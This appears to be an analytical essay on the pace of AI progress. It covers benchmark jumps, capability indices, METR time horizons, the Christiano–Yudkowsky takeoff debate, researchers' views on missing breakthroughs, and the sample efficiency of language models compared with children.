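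### Bursts and long waits

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) analyzed a much larger set of records, covering 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. Their nine sources include data on superconductors, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 lap times. For AI, they used 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results.

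Yin and Wang counted the attempts at each task that beat every earlier one. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the n-th would set a record with probability 1/n, and the number of records would grow like the logarithm of n, with about 7 in the first thousand attempts and 14 in the first million. If every attempt had the same fixed chance of setting a record, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts. In all nine domains, records accumulated faster than in the first case and slower than in the second.

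Records also came in bursts. Most attempts fell within a few long periods without a new record, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next one was likely to take.

To explain this, Yin and Wang treat a solution as a combination of many components, each with its own score. An innovator can make a radical attempt, which replaces every component at random, or an incremental attempt, which replaces one component of the best existing solution. When an incremental attempt succeeds, people move on to the next component, where improvement is easy because nobody has worked on it recently. One record therefore tends to bring others. After many failures, the component in question is probably already good and hard to beat. If Q attempts have passed since the last record, the chance of waiting at least W more is roughly

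P = 1 / (1 + W/Q)

as long as W is small compared with all the attempts so far. After 50 attempts without a record, there is an even chance of at least 50 more, and a one in four chance of at least 150 more.

Yin and Wang attribute this pattern to the interaction between radical resets and incremental refinements. But their main predictions are the same for any mixture that includes incremental attempts, even one with no radical attempts. Since refinement alone can produce bursts and plateaus, the timing of records doesn't indicate how much of a field's progress comes from breakthroughs.

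The AI evidence is also thinner than the total suggests. Each AI task has about 27 algorithms, compared with about 2,800 submissions for each contest on the data science site Kaggle. Researchers seldom publish methods that don't beat earlier ones, so many failed attempts are probably missing from the data. Every record counts equally, whether it improves the score by a tenth of a point or thirty points.

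Yin and Wang measure time in attempts rather than years. A wait of 1,000 attempts lasts two years if researchers make 500 attempts a year, but a month and a half if they make 8,000. In a growing field, a plateau that is long by this measure can therefore be short in calendar time.

### Recent steps on a broad index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

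The largest step in Epoch AI's series of records came in September 2024, when o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6. In December, the full o1 raised it to 142.7. At the rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, these steps would have taken about ten and nine months. Each came about three months after the previous record, so by AI Impacts' formula o1-mini was seven months early and o1 was six. If the two count as a single jump, it was about thirteen months early. These figures are rough, since the 90% interval for o1-mini's score alone runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

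GPT-4 may have been a larger jump. Epoch AI's series of records starts with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 126.2, so it doesn't include the record that GPT-4 broke. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores only 113.0. That gap of 13 points would equal about 20 months of progress at 8 points a year, but without earlier records nobody can tell what the rate was at the time.

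Later steps have been smaller. From January 2025 to July 2026, no model raised the record by more than 3.2 points. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a score of 167, about 4.5 points above the previous record. That gain equals four months of progress at the present rate, and it came three months after the previous record.

The acceleration in 2024 had a larger effect than the jumps. Since the first reasoning models, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Within ten months, the extra 8 points a year added more than o1-mini's initial step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four measures, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

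Sharp changes in the rate of technological progress have often coincided with discontinuities, or jumps ahead of trend. In AI Impacts' study, 15 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace says the pattern needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

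### Leaps on single tests

Scores on single benchmarks have risen far more abruptly. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the environments and that the best AI model at its launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September, less than six months after the launch.

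The size of that leap in years depends almost entirely on the baseline. Before March, there were no results to extrapolate. Between March and July, the record rose by about 7 points a month, and at that rate Astra's gain of 32.5 points would have taken more than four months. It took about six weeks, so Astra was only about three months early. The score also depends on the harness, the program that connects a model to the environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context.

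When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but these corrections can't account for most of the 90-point rise.

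Large, rapid gains on benchmarks are common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. The gain on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, was smaller, from 56.3% to 69.9%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still scored higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows.

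### How a smooth index can contain jumpy tests

A model's score on a test often follows an S-curve as its general ability rises:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a determines how steep the curve is. Epoch AI assumes a curve of this kind for each benchmark when it calculates its index. The score rises fastest when c is close to d, so the same improvement in ability can produce a large jump on one test and almost no change on another. Suppose a test goes from 5% to 95% as the index rises by 14 points, which takes a year at the present rate. A new model that adds 3 points to the index would raise the score from 35% to 65% in the middle of the curve, but only from 0.5% to 1.7% near the bottom.

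This explains much of what happened on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%, is at 155.0 on the index. If the test had the steepness assumed above, Opus 5 at 161.6 should have scored about 7%, and Astra at 167 about 44%. Astra actually scored 62.7%, which isn't very far from that, but Opus 5 scored 30%, far above its predicted 7%. Opus 5 didn't even set a record on the Capabilities Index, where Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a broad index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where Opus 5 led Fable 5 by a single point, while its widest margin on any test was in learning in unfamiliar environments. Opus 5 evidently had a strength that a single number for general ability can't represent.

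An average over many tests hides a large gain on any one of them. If an index weighted forty tests equally, Fable 5.2's 37-point gain in robot control would raise it by less than one point. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. A reader who saw only such summaries would think that progress came in small steps in every area.

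Whether these hidden jumps matter depends on what the reader wants to know. The average may be the better guide for an employer who needs a system to do a whole job, because a leap in one skill is little use if others lag behind. But sometimes a jump on one measure is enough to have a large effect, as it was with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive power cheaper, so they may not have been a discontinuity in overall value. Yet they were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight, and that jump changed warfare. A government worried about one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, has to track it separately.

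### Time horizons, and the limits of the ruler

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Unlike a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%, the time horizon has no upper limit, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks.

METR (2026) published estimates in January that put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, a little over one doubling from Opus 4.5. At the long-run rate since 2019 of one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken about eight months, but it took just over two. This is roughly the size of o1-mini's jump on the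 Capabilities Index.

As on the index, growth accelerated. The January estimates imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a doubling about every four months, or eightfold growth a year. These estimates differ partly because METR revised its tasks and methods, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

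METR's time horizons can no longer show whether the most capable models have jumped ahead of trend. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above that unreliable with its present tasks. It could therefore hardly detect a jump in the true horizon from 20 hours to 200 between the next two models. METR also skips some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Such a gap can make several small steps look like one large one.

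### Christiano and Yudkowsky

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated jumps in September 2021, before most of these measurements existed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They discussed *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay in which Christiano predicted that AI would transform the economy gradually by the standards of the debate. He expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within one. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected a much more abrupt change around the point where machines reach general human ability. He had defended a similar position against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

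Some of the disagreement was about words. Christiano called his view slow takeoff, but argued that it meant AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems would matter a great deal before superintelligent ones existed. Yudkowsky (2021) objected that "sooner" was disingenuous. People who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from 2021.

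Christiano's best argument is that competition makes jumps rare. Before anyone can build a system that transforms the economy, someone can build a slightly worse one that is still worth a lot of money. If many well-funded groups are looking for such opportunities, they take each one as it appears, and nobody finds a large gain that everybody else has missed. Jumps should therefore be most common where few people are trying. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky overestimated the size of the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Companies had invested little in Go before DeepMind did, so anyone who made the effort could have progressed rapidly. He suggested looking instead at whether neural networks noticeably jumped ahead in chess, where people had steadily improved programs for decades. AI Impacts' chess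 data, which run to 2018, contain no jump of more than ten years' progress.

Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that a smooth curve may not help predict the things people care about. Somebody can nearly always find a quantity that rose smoothly before a great change, but they learn which quantity to look at and what it meant only after the change. For example, nobody could predict from a language model's loss whether it would be able to write software. Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains differ much less than the two species' abilities do, so a modest change in design may bring an enormous change in ability once it passes some threshold.

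The broad measures since 2021 support Christiano's view on jumps. Investment in AI has grown enormously, as his argument requires, and the largest step on the Capabilities Index since GPT-4 was less than a year ahead of trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts likewise says it has seen no argument that justifies putting the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considers the question open.

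Extending the index in June 2024 at 8 points a year would have predicted about 148 for September 2026, but the actual record was 167. The 19-point error equals more than two years of progress at the old rate, and it built up without any single jump of that size. Single abilities have also been hard to forecast. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence, and both men had thought it unlikely.

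Christiano's argument also assumes that competitors can see and copy each other's advances. Yin and Wang found that people in one series of programming contests set about 2.3 times as many records when everyone could see the leading solutions as when those solutions were hidden. In contests with hidden solutions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of setting one fell steeply. Leading AI developers now keep most of their methods secret, so one of them could conceivably pull ahead even with many competitors.

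None of this tests the break that Yudkowsky mainly had in mind, which would come when AI systems can do AI research at least as well as people. The nearest evidence is a November 2026 assessment by METR, which estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Christiano's view predicts partial speedups like this in the years before full automation, but Yudkowsky's view doesn't exclude them. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months and considered the risk of further acceleration significant. The speedup estimate is subjective and covers a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

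## Whether further breakthroughs are needed, and for what

Leading researchers disagree about whether AI needs another breakthrough, partly because they have different goals. A developer may only want next year's model to be better than this year's, while an employer may want a system that can take over most office work. Another goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people in every mental ability. A few researchers want a machine that learns from its own experience, as an animal does. Present methods could be enough for some of these goals but not others.

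*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, separates two questions: whether scaling will keep bringing gains, and whether those gains will ever amount to general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects the gains but doubts they will be enough. In November 2025, after an interview in which he seemed to announce the end of scaling, he clarified that models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

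Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has one of the strictest definitions of AGI. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* that he requires every human cognitive ability, including those that let Einstein invent a theory and Picasso a style, as well as an athlete's physical skill. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that by such standards a human being is not an AGI, because people lack most knowledge and learn what they need on the job. He wants to build something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who could learn any job but might not be able to do one on the first day. A system that did most office work well but could not learn anything new would satisfy many employers, but it would not meet Hassabis's definition or Sutskever's goal.

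### Why known methods might be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks present methods may be enough, or nearly enough. In February 2026, he told Patel in *Dario Amodei* that he still believed a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter much less than seven basic factors, which are raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two ways of keeping the calculations numerically stable. He thinks reinforcement learning follows the same rule, since scores on many kinds of task rise steadily with the logarithm of training time.

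Amodei's target is a "country of geniuses in a data center", many copies of a system that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as office workers do. He put the chance of reaching it at 90% within ten years and roughly even within one to three years. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

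People who share Amodei's view often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that building human knowledge into a system repeatedly helped at first, then stopped helping, and was overtaken by more general methods that used far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the methods worth pursuing, because both can use as much computation as becomes available.

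Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports Amodei less than its reputation suggests. Sutton explained which kind of new method tends to succeed, but he never claimed that the methods of 2019 were sufficient. He also wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A language model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, so one could fairly cite the essay against language models too.

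### One or two missing ideas

In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably need one or two more big innovations. He was certain that large models like today's would be a key component, and unsure only whether they would be the whole system. In an April interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved problems that AGI would require. Continual learning means that a system learns new things after its main training without losing what it learned before. He also wants AI to perform more consistently across subjects, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

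Hassabis's forecast for AGI has changed faster than his list of the breakthroughs it still needs. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years, in April around 2030, and in October within two to three years, so the latest date in his range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It also reports that Hassabis admitted using urgent language partly to make governments take AI seriously. His October estimate depends on somebody soon solving problems that he calls unsolved, and nobody can reliably forecast whether that will happen.

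Hassabis has proposed a test of AI creativity. A developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, Free Press Journal reports. The answer wouldn't be in the training data, but the system would also have far less text to learn from than today's models, so a failure might reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of creativity.

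### Sutskever and Karpathy on learning

Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks a new age of research has begun. He told Patel that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a hundred times more compute would roughly halve the reducible loss, but nobody can say which abilities a model would gain as a result.

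Sutskever mainly argues that models generalize far worse than people, meaning they are worse at applying what they learn to new situations. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks partly with benchmarks in mind, so models score well on tests and then make odd mistakes in ordinary work.

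One reply is that people learn quickly because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to animals for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, so he thinks people's ability to learn them from little practice suggests that people have a better general method of learning than models do. Amodei agrees that people learn from less data, since models train on trillions of tokens and no person reads that many words. He guesses that this difference doesn't matter, because a developer does the training once and the finished model can then learn quickly from whatever is in its context.

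They also disagree about whether reinforcement learning will generalize. Amodei recalls that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as estimating a house price from a list of sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it expands from mathematics contests to many kinds of work. The evidence so far is mixed, since reasoning models have improved much more in mathematics than in writing fiction.

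Sutskever expects it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He has ideas about how to do it but won't describe them, so outsiders can't judge them. His company and Anthropic also have opposing commercial interests in whether breakthroughs are needed. His has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach, while Anthropic sells models built with the present one.

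Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was closer to Hassabis on the size of the problem and to Sutskever on how long it would take to solve. In October 2025, he told Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, that building agents that could work like an employee or intern would take about a decade. Existing agents lacked the necessary intelligence, computer skills and continual learning, among other things. He considered these problems difficult but tractable. He also thought models relied too much on memorized facts, and that researchers should find ways to remove some of them while preserving the models' ability to solve problems.

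### Researchers who want a different approach

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks large language models are a dead end. LeCun wants machines to learn mainly by predicting how the physical world changes, an approach the next section examines.

Sutton has also turned against the present approach. He co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He even objects to the term "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual and finds it odd that the field needs a special name for it.

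Karpathy thinks Sutton wants to build animals, while AI companies are building "ghosts", which imitate what people have written. Evolution gives animals a great deal at birth (a zebra can run within minutes). Developers can't repeat evolution, so Karpathy regards training on text as a crude but practical substitute. Sutton's criticism may not matter much for building useful software, but it matters more for building a robot that has to cope with places and objects nobody has written about.

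In a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 participants, 67% from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

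The majority is large but easy to overinterpret. Hassabis could give the same answer and still expect AGI by 2029. The report came out in March 2025, so respondents could have seen only the earliest reasoning models. Opinion also changes quickly. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, many experts expected AGI later at the end of 2025 than they had a year before, then moved their estimates earlier again within months.

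### Predictions that failed, and predictions that stand

Karpathy's doubts about agents lasted about two months. He concluded that coding agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. That month, he went from writing 80% of his code himself to leaving 80% to agents, he said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, where he would help start a team that uses its Claude models to speed up research on initial training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). His ten-year forecast was for agents that could replace an employee, so this doesn't disprove it. But agents became useful to him much sooner than he had expected, and without the continual learning he had listed as missing.

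Francesca Rossi, the IBM computer scientist who led the AAAI report, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that some models could solve Olympiad problems but still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She saw this as a limit of deep learning and proposed combining neural networks with explicit rules that check their answers. AI has now solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems, so mathematics is a poor example of such a limit. Her complaint about inconsistency has held up better, as Tom's Guide still described AI in October 2026 as capable of difficult mathematics but prone to basic logical mistakes.

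Most of the failed predictions were about particular tasks, such as drawing inferences about a tightrope walker, writing software or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Once developers know what a task is, they can collect examples of it and train models on them. Success at these tasks is therefore weak evidence against Sutskever's claim that models need this preparation and people don't. It is better evidence against the view that poor generalization will keep AI from being useful.

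Most of the claims that still hold are about how systems learn. Models don't automatically update their knowledge from experience, and they still need vastly more text than a person does. Nobody has shown that a model can pass Hassabis's relativity test.

Optimistic forecasts can also come true without the expected consequences. In 2023, Amodei told Patel that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to distinguish from one with a well-educated person. Patel agrees that this came true, but he had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work too, and it hasn't. Amodei likewise says that a model that writes 90% of the lines of code is still far from doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, which include testing, setting up computers and writing design documents.

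### Does office work require learning on the job?

Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He rates language models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them to improve as he would a new employee. He doubts that AI will change the economy very much unless models can learn from such coaching.

Amodei replies that coding agents have done well without it. An engineer may take six months to learn a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel answers that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already in the code. In many other jobs, people learn by watching colleagues and making mistakes, and nobody writes the lessons down.

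A million-token context, the length Amodei discusses, holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so an employee taking in information at the same rate would take in about 20 million tokens. The employee doesn't need to remember most of it, and good notes might be enough for many jobs. Amodei expects longer contexts to help and thinks there is a good chance that developers will solve continual learning within a year or two. But he also thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without continual learning. If he is right, AI is much closer to earning that much than to becoming the kind of learner that Sutton or Sutskever wants.

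### When a new idea counts as scaling

Amodei's hypothesis is broad enough to include many new ideas. Of his seven items, only compute, the amount of data and the length of training are clearly quantities. Improvements in the others, such as better data, a new training objective or a trick for numerical stability, could come from research. When reinforcement learning began to produce reasoning models, Amodei could therefore count it as further scaling. Sutskever doubts that "scaling" is the right word for this change, since developers had found a different way to use their compute. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation".

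The size of the gain from a new idea is a better guide to its importance than whether it is called a breakthrough. Ho and Berg estimate that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in training compute. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, that increase would have taken about 1.6 years, so the new idea brought those scores forward by about that long. The gain is substantial, but it doesn't show that scale alone could never have produced it.

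The new idea also depended on scale. Years before reasoning models, Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent that learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that it was far too early, because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward. If a task takes 20 actions and a random agent has a 1% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, which is too rare for it to learn anything. If a language model's knowledge raises that chance to 90% per action, the agent succeeds in 12% of attempts, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the actions that led to those successes.

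Both scale and ideas therefore contributed to this success. Sutskever points out that inventing an idea may take little compute. Researchers trained AlexNet on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But as Patel replied, the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales. This history gives some support to Hassabis's middle position, that new methods will build on large models, though it can't rule out LeCun and Sutton's view that the next useful method will need a different foundation.

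### The gaps that doubters agree on

The doubters disagree about what should replace or extend present methods, but their lists of missing abilities overlap a good deal. The Decoder reports that the AAAI panel's list also includes understanding cause and effect.

| Missing ability | Who names it |
|---|---|
| Learning continually after training | Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy, Sutton, AAAI panel |
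| Applying knowledge well beyond the training data | Sutskever, Karpathy, Rossi |
| Performing consistently across tasks | Hassabis, Sutskever, Rossi |
| Remembering what matters over long periods | Hassabis, AAAI panel |
| Planning and reasoning over long periods | Hassabis, AAAI panel |
| Understanding and acting in the physical world | Hassabis, LeCun, AAAI panel |

These gaps may be connected. A system that generalized as well as a person would probably also learn from fewer examples and make fewer strange mistakes, which is why Sutskever puts generalization first. Engineering alone might improve memory, for example by choosing what to keep in the context, but continual learning may require changing how networks store knowledge.

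## Learning from few examples and from the physical world

In Sutskever's comparison, the student who did well after 100 hours of practice had better sample efficiency than the one who needed 10,000, meaning she improved more per example. Sample efficiency in people and models is easiest to compare in language, because researchers can count the words each learns from.

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023). By age 14, that adds up to between 28 million and about 100 million words. Language models are trained on trillions of words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times the most a 14-year-old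 would have heard. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). That is about 14 trillion words, or 140,000 times that child's total. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model on nearly as many words.

### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that evolution did much of a child's learning in advance. Evolution could have supplied a good method of learning and some innate structure, which is what Sutskever thinks models lack. But it can't have supplied the missing text, because fourteen trillion words take up about 80 trillion bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain.

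Children also see, touch and talk to people. Researchers have tried to give models some of these advantages in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no entry in the track for images and text beat the organizers' baseline models. Entries that learned by interacting with a teacher model didn't beat the best text-only entries either. This may only mean that nobody has found a good way to use images or conversation in such small models. Still, children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight probably doesn't explain most of the gap between children and models.

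A better objection is that models learn far more than children do. A large model can discuss case law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. If a fact comes up once in every ten billion words, someone who hears 100 million words has about a 1% chance of encountering it. Models therefore need much of their training text for breadth, and the gap is smaller on narrower skills. In the first BabyLM Challenge, the winning models outscored Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of tokens, on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

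Breadth doesn't explain the gap in StarCraft II, a strategy game, because DeepMind's AlphaStar learned only that game. It first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, compares this with an imaginary professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That adds up to about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

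Children may also do far more computing per word than language models do. On Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a brain does about 9 × 10²⁴ in 14 years, a few times the training compute of Google's PaLM. Spread over 100 million words, that is about 10¹⁷ calculations per word, while training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per word. Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, and Kurzweil's figure could be wrong by orders of magnitude. But even a thousandth of the brain's total would be more than 100 times what Chinchilla used per word. Choshen and colleagues also think that, on some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child does. If they are right, developers might be able to get models to learn more from each word by using more compute on it.

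### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can learn from very few examples if they are in its prompt. For instance, a language model given the plurals of three invented words will usually form the plural of a fourth by the same rule. This in-context learning may take no more examples than a person would need. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test a harder version of it, and models have improved rapidly on that test.

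Amodei relies on in-context learning when he says that the inefficiency of training may not matter. But the BabyLM results suggest that quick learning in a prompt depends on slow learning beforehand. Choshen and colleagues say that in-context learning has been hard to produce in models as small as those in their competition, and call it an open problem. A model also retains what it learns from a prompt only while the text stays in its context.

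### The supply of text

Sample efficiency would matter less if developers could always get more data. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that if existing trends continue, training sets will be about as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers keep training models on more text than is optimal for their size.

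*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for initial training grows fourfold. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a developer with four times the compute needs twice the text, so demand for text doubles every year. A method that reaches the same loss with 1/k of the text would therefore postpone the shortage by about log₂ k years.

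The simplest such method is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over a collection of text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink rapidly. Four passes are therefore worth about two doublings of the text supply, or about two years of growth in training data.

Many skills outside text have never had much data. The forum post's example is psychotherapy, where privacy rules out most recordings and even professors struggle to show students a real session. Private business deals also leave few records, and there may be no video of a factory worker using an obscure tool.

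### Getting more from the same words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to at most 100 million words of training text in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organizers provide a collection of text, mostly speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Many of the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two pieces of text, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one.

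Some teams in the competition soon made up for limited data with more compute by training on their small datasets many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between an entry's training compute and its performance. The organizers then set a limit of about ten passes over the data, partly because no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. The following year, some entries still beat the best earlier methods, and compute no longer fully explained the ranking, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Better methods evidently produced part of the gain.

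In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss a model could reach with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. The usual remedies, making more passes over the text and training larger models, soon stopped helping. After too many passes, a model overfits, which means that it learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

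They first changed the weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which discourages a network from memorizing. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43, compared with a best result of 3.75 for the standard method.

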